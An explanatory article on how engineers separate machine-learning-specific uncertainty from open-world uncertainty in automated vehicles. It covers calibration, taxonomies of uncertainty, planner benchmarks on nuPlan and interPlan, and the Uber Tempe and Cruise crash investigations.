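Networks can also fail on images that hardly differ from ones they handle well. In one example that Abrecht and colleagues cite, pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person. In video, a detector may detect a pedestrian in one frame, miss them in the next and detect them again in the third, which makes it hard for the tracking software to estimate the pedestrian's movement. An attacker can exploit this weakness by placing a pattern in the scene designed to make the network miss a stop sign.

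A simplified calculation shows why small changes to an image can matter. Suppose that a network's score for "pedestrian" were a weighted sum of a million pixel values, and that changing any pixel by one brightness step moved the score by 0.00001. Random noise of one step per pixel would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01. An attacker who knew the weights could choose the direction of each change so that all the effects added up, moving the score by 10 without visibly changing the picture. Real networks are more complex, but they also combine many inputs.

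A hand-written formula with a million terms would be just as vulnerable, but programmers rarely write such formulas. Their rules also have abrupt thresholds, such as the speed above which Ford's cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles, though programmers know where those thresholds are. How much deliberate attacks matter depends on the system. In the train project, attacks were so unlikely, according to the risk analysis, that Schnitzer and colleagues left them out and concentrated on natural disturbances such as dust on the lens.

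### Confidence that does not match the error rate

A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, which other software can use to decide how far to rely on it. The detector is calibrated if these scores match its success rate, so that, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) puts it, a prediction with a score of 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. To measure the mismatch, engineers sort *N* detections into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

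ECE = (*n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*)|*a*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>| + (*n*<sub>2</sub>/*N*)|*a*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>| + …

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of detections in bin *m*, *c<sub>m</sub>* is their average score, and *a<sub>m</sub>* is the share of them that are correct. If every detection has a score of 0.8 and only 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.2.

Mahin and colleagues found large differences between detectors. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, an older design that proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain. The ECE of DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. But DETR's overall score was only 0.28 on clear days, perhaps because the shared training settings did not suit it, so its result may not be typical of transformers.

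The three YOLO detectors had an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.02 in every condition, with slightly lower values in bad weather than on clear days, but at night they lost more than half of their overall score. ECE counts only the boxes a detector produces, so a pedestrian without a box does not affect it. Many boxes with confidence scores near zero can also keep the ECE low, because nearly all of them are wrong, which matches their scores.

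Engineers can correct the scores after training. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output *z* by a constant *T* before converting it into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*/*T*</sup>). A raw output of 2 becomes 0.88 if *T* = 1 and 0.73 if *T* = 2. Engineers choose *T* using labelled images, so the correction is reliable only for similar images.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the correction from object to object. The method compares the network's internal representation of each object with those of training objects that the network detected correctly, and adjusts the confidence according to the similarity. In tests with a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on the nuScenes driving data set, it outperformed standard corrections on both familiar and altered data. It can help with an unfamiliar object only if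 the network's representation of that object is also unfamiliar. A new kind of vehicle that the network represents as an ordinary car would keep its high confidence score.

Overconfidence can matter even in a function that looks harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a driver assistance system that permits hands-off driving only when its perception software has high confidence that the road is suitable. If the software wrongly accepts a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where steering is still necessary. Under ISO 26262, the paper concludes that unintended activation requires only ordinary quality management, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, it still identifies a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and traces one possible cause to a hidden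 flaw in what the network had learned.

Hand-written software can also give a wrong estimate of its own accuracy. But when it estimates distance from a radar echo, for example, engineers can derive the expected error from the sensor's measured noise. The derivation fails if the echo reaches the sensor by bouncing off a crash barrier, though engineers can at least check whether its assumptions cover that case.

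### Weights that nobody can interpret

Engineers can inspect every weight in a neural network and still not know why it missed a pedestrian. The network forms its own features during training, which rarely correspond to anything a person would name, and its layers combine them in ways that are hard to follow. As a result, Abrecht and colleagues explain, safety arguments have to rely mostly on statistical black-box tests.

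Errors in a learned component are harder to trace than errors in hand-written software. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard detectors find light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The cause could be unbalanced training data, the choice of loss function or the choice of performance measure. In hand-written software, engineers could trace one missed pedestrian to the rule that rejected them. Large conventional programs are also hard to understand as a whole, but engineers can usually examine them piece by piece.

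### New errors after retraining

When engineers find a weakness in a network, they often add suitable images and train it further. This can change any of the weights, including those that correct detections depended on. Suppose the old version found 9,500 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one finds 9,600. The new version may have found 300 pedestrians that the old one missed and missed 200 that the old one found. Engineers will notice those 200 only if they compare the two versions case by case.

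Many developers start from a general-purpose network and fine-tune it. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, argue that fine-tuning makes all earlier proofs and validations of the original network obsolete because it changes the weights. They base this on how training works, not on an experiment, and "obsolete" is probably too strong for test results. A network that did well before fine-tuning is still a better starting point than one that did badly. Engineers can also repeat tests on stored images with little effort, though repeating a million kilometres of test drives would take far more.

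Changes to hand-written code can also break functions that used to work, but a programmer who edits one rule leaves the others unchanged and can trace which parts of the program use its result. Nobody can trace the effects of a changed weight in that way.

### Lists of safety concerns

Engineers have collected these problems into lists so that a safety case can address them one by one. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch named nine in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). Abrecht and colleagues, including two of the same engineers, later expanded the list to 14. They define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a neural network, so it comes one step before the causal chain in ISO 21448. If a car meets an unfamiliar sign that requires it to stop, the sign is the triggering condition, and the safety concern is that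 the training data contained nothing similar. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, no hazard results.

| Group | Safety concerns | Specific to deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail; the data cover it incompletely; it changes over time | No |
| Data and data sets | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; data are biased; development data differ from those in operation | Yes |
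| Network characteristics | Design choices in training have side effects; uncertainty estimates are unreliable; small changes have large effects; nobody can interpret the network | Yes |
| Analysis and evaluation | Intention, specification and implementation diverge; performance measures ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown | No |

By this count, six of the 14 concerns apply to any component of an automated vehicle. Each concern is grouped by its main source, but several have more than one. Incomplete coverage of the ODD weakens the requirements and tests for any component, but with a network it also affects how the component behaves. A new camera can cause errors in a hand-written brightness threshold as well as in a network, although the list treats differences between development and operation as specific to deep learning.

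Abrecht and colleagues accept such overlaps and sometimes keep two related entries for practical reasons. For example, they separate changes in the world from differences in how engineers record and process data, because engineers control only the latter. A monitor that detects unusual images might help with both.

A longer list in *AI Hazard Management* contains 24 "AI hazards" that Schnitzer and colleagues gathered from the literature on many applications. Several of them would also occur in a car without learned components:

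- an inadequately specified ODD
- an unsuitable degree of automation
- badly planned performance requirements
- insufficient documentation of the development
- too little information for users, which can lead to misuse
- missing hardware requirements

The first and third of these are specification problems, and the fifth leads to the kind of misuse the NTSB found in the BlueCruise crashes. Two others, data drift and concept drift, start with a change in the world. They are on the list because a network trained on old data does not adapt by itself, but neither does a hand-written rule.

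*Landscape of AI safety concerns* turns this list into a procedure. Engineers select the concerns that apply to their system, break each into specific goals, and write pass-or-fail requirements. One requirement for the network that detects the track ahead of the driverless train covers label errors. Engineers train the same type of network once on accurate labels and once on deliberately corrupted ones, and the difference in accuracy must stay below a limit. Another requirement sets a minimum accuracy for every difficult condition in the ODD, such as poor light or partly hidden track.

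The case study gives no values for these limits because Schnitzer and colleagues leave them to experts on each project. It also assumes that the ODD has already been specified properly, although an inadequate ODD is one of the AI hazards on the underlying list. The example therefore sets aside much of the open-context uncertainty before the procedure begins. The procedure also does not estimate how likely the train is to cause harm. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it mainly strengthens confidence that the developers have dealt with the AI-specific problems, so a safety case also needs other evidence.

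### Properties that conventional software shares

Some properties often attributed to AI also occur in complex software with no learned component. One is emergent behaviour, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes as impossible to predict from knowledge of a system's parts and their interactions alone. For example, one hand-written module might slow the car whenever the gap ahead shrinks, while another speeds it up whenever it falls behind the surrounding traffic. Each may work correctly, but together they could make the car repeatedly speed up and slow down, causing another vehicle to hit it from behind.

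Non-determinism is another source of uncertainty. Abbaspour and colleagues refer to the "stochastic nature of AI algorithms", which describes training better than driving. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs produce different networks. Mahin and colleagues fixed the random numbers to make their experiment repeatable. Their results therefore don't show how much each detector would vary between training runs, and small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

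After training, a typical detector's weights stay fixed, and the same image gives the same bounding boxes. Tiny deviations can occur because processors work on many numbers in parallel and round the intermediate results, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Hand-written parallel software has the same problem, and its behavior may also vary between runs because a radar message arrives just before a camera image in one run and just after it in another.

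A brittle network may produce different detections from two almost identical frames, which can make it look random. Engineers who recorded the frames can usually reproduce the failure by running the network on them again. In hand-written code, by contrast, a fault that depends on the order in which messages arrive may not recur for months.

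## Where can the line between the two be drawn?

Several research groups have tried to sort an automated vehicle's uncertainties by source. They classify simple cases, such as a camera blinded by the sun, in similar ways, but they disagree about how to classify gaps in the training data. Critics of separating AI-specific from open-context uncertainty focus on the same gaps.

### Environment, observations and system

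Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, draw two diagrams with the same structure. The first applies to any technical system in an open context and shows uncertainty arising in three places: the environment, which is too complex to model completely; the observations, which come from imperfect sensors; and the system that interprets the observations and acts on them. The second applies to a learned component, and its three parts are the input space and task, the data, and the trained model.

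Nolte and colleagues use this pair of diagrams to draw the line. Somebody has to define the input space, meaning everything the component may encounter, even for hand-written software, so they don't count this need as a difference between hand-written and AI-based software. They consider only the uncertainties in the data and the model to be AI-specific.

The middle parts of the two diagrams, observations and data, correspond only loosely. Observations are what the sensors deliver while the car is driving, and noise in them, such as from a dirty lens, affects any software. Data are the examples that developers collect beforehand for training and testing, and they can have gaps, such as too few wheelchair users in the training images. Anyone who treats the two as equivalent could mistake a sensor limit for an AI-specific problem.

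### A contract for a learned component

Burton and Herd also define safety formally, as a contract. Let *i* be an input, such as a camera image, and *M*(*i*) the model's output for it. *A* stands for the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the car. *G* is the guarantee that the output must satisfy, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 cm. The ideal contract is:

for every input *i*: if *A*(*i*) is true, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is true.

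No realistic network achieves this for every input, so Burton and Herd require it only with a sufficiently high probability. If *p*(*i*) is the probability that input *i* occurs in the ODD, the condition becomes

(sum of *p*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G*) / (sum of *p*(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ *q*,

where *q* is the acceptance criterion, for example 0.999.

Nobody knows *p*(*i*) for city traffic. Developers therefore test the model on a sample and count the failures, which treats every test input as equally likely. Suppose a detector violates its guarantee for 1% of daytime inputs and 10% of night-time inputs, and half of the test images show night scenes. The measured failure rate is 5.5%, but a car that receives 10% of its inputs at night would fail on 1.9% of them, and one that receives 80% at night would fail on 8.2%. A hand-written detector with the same two failure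 rates would give the same results. The error in *p*(*i*) is therefore open-context uncertainty, even when it distorts the test results of a neural network.

| Term | What can go wrong | Without a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions *A* | The description of the ODD omits something or goes out of date | Same problem |
| Guarantee *G* | Meeting the guarantee does not ensure safe driving | Same problem, but with fewer indirect measures to choose |
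| Model *M* | The output violates the guarantee | Errors still occur, but engineers can usually trace them |
| Frequencies *p* | The estimates differ from real traffic | Same problem |
| Sample | It is too small, unrepresentative or badly labelled | It can mislead testers but does not shape the software |

Burton and Herd classify problems with *A* and *G* as specification insufficiencies and problems with *M* as performance insufficiencies. Uncertainty about the frequencies and the sample leads to assurance uncertainty, because developers don't know how far the measured failure rate is from the real one.

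The guarantee is the hardest term to assign to one side. "Avoid collisions" applies to any car, but engineers can't test a network for it directly, so they have to translate it into measurable properties, such as the share of pedestrians the network detects or its robustness to noise. A mistake in that translation is a specification insufficiency, although some of the properties matter mainly because the component is learned.

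### Layers and factors

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a scheme that Kläs and Vollmer developed, which divides uncertainty into three nested layers. The innermost layer is model fit, the error that remains even with good inputs. The next layer is data quality, the additional error from poor inputs such as dark or blurred images. The outer layer is scope compliance, whether the model is working in the conditions for which its developers tested it.

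For example, developers might design a model to recognize the traffic signs used in Germany in 2016. The model would be outside its intended scope on an American road, and eventually in Germany too, because the country introduced, changed or abolished more than 40 signs in 2017. If the model misreads 1% of signs in good images and 4% in the whole test set, model fit accounts for one percentage point of the error and data quality for the other three, but neither figure measures how often the model would misread American signs.

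The outer two layers would also affect hand-written software. According to Kläs, even the innermost layer includes some error that no model could avoid. "Data quality" in this scheme refers to inputs during use, so it corresponds to Burton and Herd's "observations", not their "data".

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, identify seven factors that make perception uncertain. Three would exist even without machine learning: a concept such as "pedestrian" may be vague, information the car needs may be hidden, and the sensors have limits. Two more, inconsistent labels and uncertainty about what the model has learned, arise mainly from machine learning. The other two concern the example situations used in development, which may not cover the whole ODD and may differ from what the car meets on the road. Both can also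 affect hand-written software, but a neural network depends much more directly on the examples.

These factors influence one another. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. It is unclear whether this includes someone pushing a scooter along with one foot. If developers leave the question open, they may collect too few images of such people, and labellers may disagree about them. The network then learns an unclear boundary, so the vague concept causes errors that appear in the model. Disagreement among labellers can therefore help engineers find concepts that need a better definition.

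The schemes could classify four different failures as follows:

| Failure | Burton and Herd | Kläs | Czarnecki and Salay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun turns part of the image white | Observations | Data quality | Sensor and situation |
| Training images contain no wheelchair users | Data | Model fit or scope compliance | Coverage in development |
| A new road sign appears after release | Environment | Scope compliance | Difference between development and operation |
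| The network misses a clearly visible pedestrian of a common kind | Model | Model fit | Model |

The wheelchair case is harder to classify. If the developers included wheelchair users in the model's intended scope, the model performs poorly on part of that scope; otherwise, the car is using the model outside it. An investigator would have to read the scope definition to decide, just as they would have to read the requirements to tell whether a failure in low sun is a specification or a performance insufficiency.

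### Kinds of ignorance

Gansch and Adee do not sort uncertainty by where it comes from. Their three categories, aleatory, epistemic and ontological, describe how knowledge falls short, and each can occur on either side of the line:

| | Open context | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Whether a child will step out from behind the next van | Which of many possible networks a training run will produce |
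| Epistemic | How often children step out on a particular street | How often the network misses children in rain |
| Ontological | A kind of vehicle that nobody has considered | A misleading image feature that the network relies on and nobody suspects |

Engineers need to classify uncertainty both by its source, to know which part of the car or its specification to examine, and by the kind of ignorance involved, to know what work might help. More observations can reduce epistemic uncertainty. For ontological uncertainty, engineers need to analyze the traffic environment more broadly and then extend the car's model of the world.

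Gansch and Adee illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two categories, cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The classifier gives no output for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the unknown objects. Out of 1,000 objects, it would therefore miss about 40 of the 900 known ones and 70 of the 100 unknown ones. More training images of cars and pedestrians could help only with the 40 known objects. A hand-written classifier with the same two categories would also have difficulty with the 70 unknown ones.

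### The pedestrian between parked cars

Nolte and colleagues want engineers to distinguish AI-specific risks from those of the open context, yet they also criticise research and standards for splitting safety work too strictly into AI and non-AI parts. They reconcile these positions by proposing that engineers first decide how the car must behave on the road, without considering how they will build it. Engineers can then derive what this behaviour requires of sensors, learned components and conventional software.

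Where the line falls also depends on what counts as AI. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as one that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte and colleagues adopt this definition and point out that it includes older expert systems, which draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. These systems need not contain anything learned from data, so the standard's definition covers slightly more than learned components.

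Their hypothetical example concerns a car on a straight city street with one lane in each direction and vehicles parked along the side. The car must obey traffic law and cause less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions. A pedestrian between two parked vehicles is about to step into its path. The analysis has four steps:

1. Engineers examine the car's behaviour. Following the lane too fast to brake in time is hazardous, because the car could hit the pedestrian. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
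2. They look for functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448. The car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. Behind this lies a specification insufficiency: nobody specified occluded areas, the places that the sensors cannot see into and that may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area.
3. They add occluded areas to the car's model of the world and require it to respond to occluded road users. An industry list of driving competencies already includes responding to vulnerable road users, so the new requirement extends an existing one.
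4. If learned models handle perception and decision-making, engineers also have to correct the definition of those models' input space. This produces a dataset requirement: the training data must contain labelled occluded areas.

The first three steps are the same for hand-written software, but the fourth would differ and might lead to a rule about speed. If a car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it takes about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, only the slower car stops in time. A better pedestrian detector would not save the child in front of the faster car. Engineers who started with the detector might collect thousands of additional pedestrian images without addressing the cause, which is the car's speed.

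The example illustrates the order of work but does not test it on a real system. The gap it uses is also unusually easy to describe, because geometry determines which areas a sensor can't see. Meeting the dataset requirement doesn't ensure that the network will learn to slow down. If the car still drives too fast past parked vans after training on plenty of suitable examples, the remaining problem is probably in the learning.

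### When data replace a specification

Many categories in perception have no such geometric definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that this is a reason developers use machine learning, in which they give the software examples instead. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair does not fit that description. A maximum height of eight feet covers nearly all pedestrians, but also dogs and litter bins. Adding conditions does not solve the problem, because "leg" and "torso" are just as hard to define in terms of pixels.

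The main objection to a clean separation is that when examples replace a definition, a gap in the specification becomes a gap in the data. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe the requirements of autonomous vehicles as implicit in the training data. Burton and Herd call the datasets an "implicit specification" and treat their gaps as a form of specification insufficiency. Nolte and colleagues, however, regard questions of class labels and data coverage as very specific to AI. Under the last two views, the wheelchair users missing from the data would thus fall on different sides of the line.

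Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, accept part of the objection but keep the distinction. They call the sources of uncertainty "entangled" and note that noisy and incomplete inputs are often the reason for using AI, which then introduces uncertainty of its own. But they argue that some safety problems come from the difficulty of the task, whichever technique is used, while others come from a particular AI technique.

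Salay and Czarnecki also think a training set is a poor substitute for a specification, because it covers only its examples, while a specification can cover infinitely many cases. They propose writing the strongest partial specification that engineers can formulate, along with a separate document that sets requirements for the data. The partial specification might require that a pedestrian still be classified as a pedestrian when snow appears in the image or when the person moves to another part of it. Engineers can check this without a complete definition of a pedestrian.

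With both documents, engineers can narrow down why a network misses wheelchair users. If neither document covers them, the specification is incomplete. If the data requirements include them but the dataset does not, the developers did not meet the requirements. If the dataset contains many good examples and the network still fails, the fault is more likely in the model or its training. However, the number of examples needed may depend on the network, since one might need a hundred and another ten thousand. The objection therefore holds to the extent that engineers cannot write an adequate data requirement without knowing something about the model.

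The two uncertainties are easier to separate for functions that don't need human categories such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers check whether each safety requirement needs machine learning, and program the function by hand if it doesn't. They consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" impossible to specify completely, but think engineers could specify and program "detect obstacles within 10 meters". The second requirement is stricter, since pedestrians are obstacles. Burton and Herd suggest the same simplification. It doesn't work for every function, because a car must recognize that an object is a person to predict whether it will start walking. Detecting obstacles can also be difficult. Radar, for example, can confuse bridges with stopped cars.

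Salay and Czarnecki also compared the effects of a missing specification with those of software that nobody can interpret. For each, they calculated the share of the verification and testing methods recommended in ISO 26262 that would remain applicable, giving double weight to highly recommended methods.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
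| No specification, interpretable software | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, uninterpretable software | 26% | 97% |

A missing specification rules out about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. Uninterpretable software rules out most of the verification methods, such as inspecting the code, but hardly affects testing. These different effects are a reason to treat the two problems separately, even if they often occur together. Salay and Czarnecki based these proportions on their own judgement of which methods apply, and they give no figure for components with both problems, which include most pedestrian detectors.

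### Machine learning and the Vee

Safety engineers often picture development as a V. On the left side, they refine requirements for the whole car into requirements for individual pieces of software. On the right side, they test the pieces, then increasingly large assemblies, each against the requirements at its level. Nolte and colleagues report Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee".

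How much engineers can conclude from a test depends on how confident they already were that the software is safe. A rigorous development process gives them good reason for confidence, which the test then confirms or refutes. Suppose safe software always passes a certain test and unsafe software passes it half the time. If the engineers were 90% confident beforehand, a pass raises their confidence to about 95%. If they were only 10% confident, it rises to about 18%. Without a strong argument from the development process, they need far more testing.

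Koopman has made the point in other forms. *Live Talk* (2024), his summary of a workshop presentation, refers to "fundamental incompatibilities" between machine learning and conventional safety engineering. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a seminar report he co-wrote with Troubitsyna, Alvarez and others, describes it as widely accepted that AI disrupts safety engineering.

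Nolte and colleagues reply that the open context also breaks the V-model, because developers cannot write complete requirements at the top if they don't know everything the car will encounter. This is compatible with Koopman's argument, since the two problems arise at different points in the model. The open context leaves the requirements for the whole car incomplete, even if all its software is hand-written. Machine learning breaks the link between a detailed requirement and the lines of code that fulfil it, which would be the main problem for a network that sorts screws in a closed factory.

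Koopman and Wagner list problems of both kinds when they ask where the V-model fails. Besides requirements hidden in training data, they mention "controllability", the chance that a driver can prevent harm when something fails. It's unclear how to rate this for a car without a driver, whether or not its software is learned.

### Same traffic, different planners

A more direct approach is to test different technology in the same traffic. The simulator nuPlan allows this for planning. It uses recordings from four cities and gives each planner the positions of surrounding objects, so errors in camera images do not affect the results. It scores planners from 0 to 100 on safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. If a planner causes a collision, its score for that scenario is zero.

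The most common test, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios, mostly of ordinary driving. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, created a harder test, interPlan. They added roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and other difficulties to nuPlan scenes, or changed the destination so that the car had to change lanes. Its 80 scenarios were new to all the planners.

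| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

PDM-Closed comes from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). It generates several trajectories along the lane, simulates each and selects the one with the highest score. IDM is a simpler rule for following the car ahead.

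Both kinds of planner did much worse on interPlan, but they failed in different ways. In the lane-change scenarios, the hand-written planners PDM-Closed and IDM never collided, but they also never reached the required lane because they cannot change lanes. GameFormer reached it in 30% of cases but left the drivable area in 70%. PDM-Closed scored lower than IDM in scenarios with jaywalkers (48 against 66), partly because it evaluates only the next two seconds.

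These scores do not measure risk. A planner that waits indefinitely behind a crash is a nuisance, but it gets the same score of zero as one that drives into the crash and may kill someone.

Learned planners have since caught up in ordinary traffic. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists Val14 scores of 93.8 for the learned planner GIGAFLOW and 92.1 for PDM-Closed, in simulations where other traffic reacts to the car. On interPlan, it lists 37.0 for the learned planner FlowDrive and 41.2 for PDM-Closed. A newer learned planner, *ExecDiffuser* (2026), reaches 38.4.

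Le Large and colleagues then combined PDM-Closed with a version of FlowDrive that includes some hand-written rules. The combination scored 54.1 on interPlan. On nuPlan, it caused 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. The researchers attribute the higher scores to choosing the better trajectory at each step, and the fall in collisions to a shared safety check. That check is stricter than the planners' own checks and comes with harder emergency braking, so the fall does not show that rules and learning compensate for each other's mistakes.

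Better rules made a larger difference. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) extended PDM-Closed to change lanes, plan a new route at every step and relax some traffic rules when something blocked its way. The new planner, RAD, scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed, while its Val14 score stayed at 92. Much of the apparent difficulty of rare traffic therefore came from missing capabilities that engineers could add.

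However, RAD is not entirely hand-written, because it also considers trajectories that Ghosh and colleagues extracted from recorded human driving. These trajectories added only about half a point on an easier set of scenarios, but there is no corresponding figure for interPlan.

The simulated traffic may also favour rule-based planners. The surrounding cars in nuPlan's reactive mode follow IDM, the rule that PDM-Closed builds on. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces them with more realistic simulated road users and finds that the benefits for rule-based planners do not carry over to this traffic. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also reports that IDM can make the surrounding cars behave unnaturally. That paper uses a version of interPlan with 335 scenarios, so its scores are not directly comparable with those above.

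Results also depend on which scenarios are chosen. The Test14-Hard test contains the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) criticises this selection as biased towards one planner's weaknesses. Some failures come from errors in the simulation rather than from the planner or the traffic. Hallgarten and colleagues examined 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60 and traced 20 to such errors, such as starting the car off the road. In another eight, the simulated cars behaved unrealistically, for instance by running a red light.

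Researchers can also swap out a smaller part. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) compares the same planners with ordinary predictions of other road users, perfect predictions, and no predictions. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of learning, because perfect predictions remove both the prediction model's errors and the uncertainty about what people will do, which any car would face.

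Comparisons between complete planners depend heavily on which hand-written planner is used. LAD, the learned planner in Ghosh and colleagues' study, scored 40 on interPlan. Learning seems to lower the score by two points relative to PDM-Closed and by 32 relative to RAD, although LAD and the traffic are the same in both comparisons.

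## How is a real failure traced to its source?

In a simulator, engineers can run the same scene with two planners and compare the results. A crash on a real street happens once, with one version of the software, so engineers have to make the comparison afterwards from the data the car recorded. They change one part of the system at a time and check whether the car would still have behaved dangerously.

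### Changing one part at a time

Take a car that hits a pedestrian at dusk. Engineers can trace the failure in five steps:

1. Replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software. If the car's decisions come out differently, the cause may be a hardware fault, the order in which messages arrived, or an input missing from the log.
2. Check whether the sensors captured the pedestrian. If nobody can find the person in the camera, lidar or radar data, retraining is unlikely to help, and the car needs a better sensor or a lower speed.
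3. Replace the output of the perception module with the true scene, which people reconstruct from the recordings, and run the rest of the software again. If the car now brakes in time, correct perception would have been enough. If it doesn't, replace the prediction as well, using the path the pedestrian really took. If the car still doesn't brake, the weakness is in planning, control or the requirements.
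4. Check whether the requirements covered the situation and whether the car was inside its ODD. A gap in the requirements is a specification insufficiency.
5. If the failure lies in a learned component and the requirements did cover the situation, search the training data for similar scenes. Missing or badly labelled examples point to the data, and plenty of good ones to the model or its training.

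Replacing the perception output requires a simulation, because the recording shows only how other people reacted to what the car really did. Companies already run similar simulations after a safety driver takes over from the software during a test. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) reports that Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and disregards cases in which nothing bad would have followed. The accuracy of that judgement depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

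A successful replacement shows that one repair would have been enough, but other repairs might also have worked. For example, if the software detected a pedestrian late, better perception and a lower speed might each have prevented the crash. The shares of different causes therefore need not add up to 100%.

Outside investigators depend on the company for most of the evidence. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of incidents in which its cars had passed stopped school buses, with synchronised images of the cars' planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users. It also asked whether each car was inside its ODD, whether any system was degraded, and what Waymo considered the cause. Such data can show at which stage the software went wrong, but none of the twelve requests specifically covers which components are learned or what their training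 data contained.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a designated crossing. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) summarises the NTSB's findings.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car would have been almost 100 metres away at its final speed of 39 mph, so the sensors were not the problem. But the software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change, it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path. It also had no goal to assign to "other" objects or to pedestrians away from a crossing, so it needed continuous tracking to predict where they were going. When it labelled her "other" again 1.5 seconds before the impact,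 it treated her as a stationary object.

If the software had labeled her correctly throughout, it would have kept the record of her movement and could probably have predicted that she would cross the car's path. A constant wrong label, such as "bicycle", might also have worked. The changing labels were dangerous because the designers had made the software discard an object's movement history whenever its label changed.

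Another design decision by Uber made the software wait one second before any emergency action, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. A car at 39 mph covers about 21 metres in that time, and full braking at 8 m/s² takes about 19 metres. Immediate braking would have stopped the car just in time or, allowing for a delay in the brakes, made the impact much slower. After the one-second wait, only 3.5 metres were left.

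Even then, Uber had not designed the system to brake hard for an imminent crash, because it expected the human operator to intervene. Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever the self-driving system was on. The operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive, and her phone was streaming a television show.

Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, and the operators regularly met them on this test circuit, which the company's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The missing goal for jaywalkers was therefore a specification insufficiency that the company's own staff could have reported. Only the changing labels point to a learned component. A lack of training images of people pushing bicycles could explain them, but a person with a bicycle is also hard to classify under a scheme with separate categories for people and bicycles.

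Macrae also examines why nobody had corrected these weaknesses earlier. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one five months before the crash, and it had no safety management system or formal safety plan. Macrae sorts such sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural domains. Investigators can find a dangerous one-second delay by replaying the log, but not the company's reasons for approving it.

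### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she ended up in the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which includes a redacted technical analysis.

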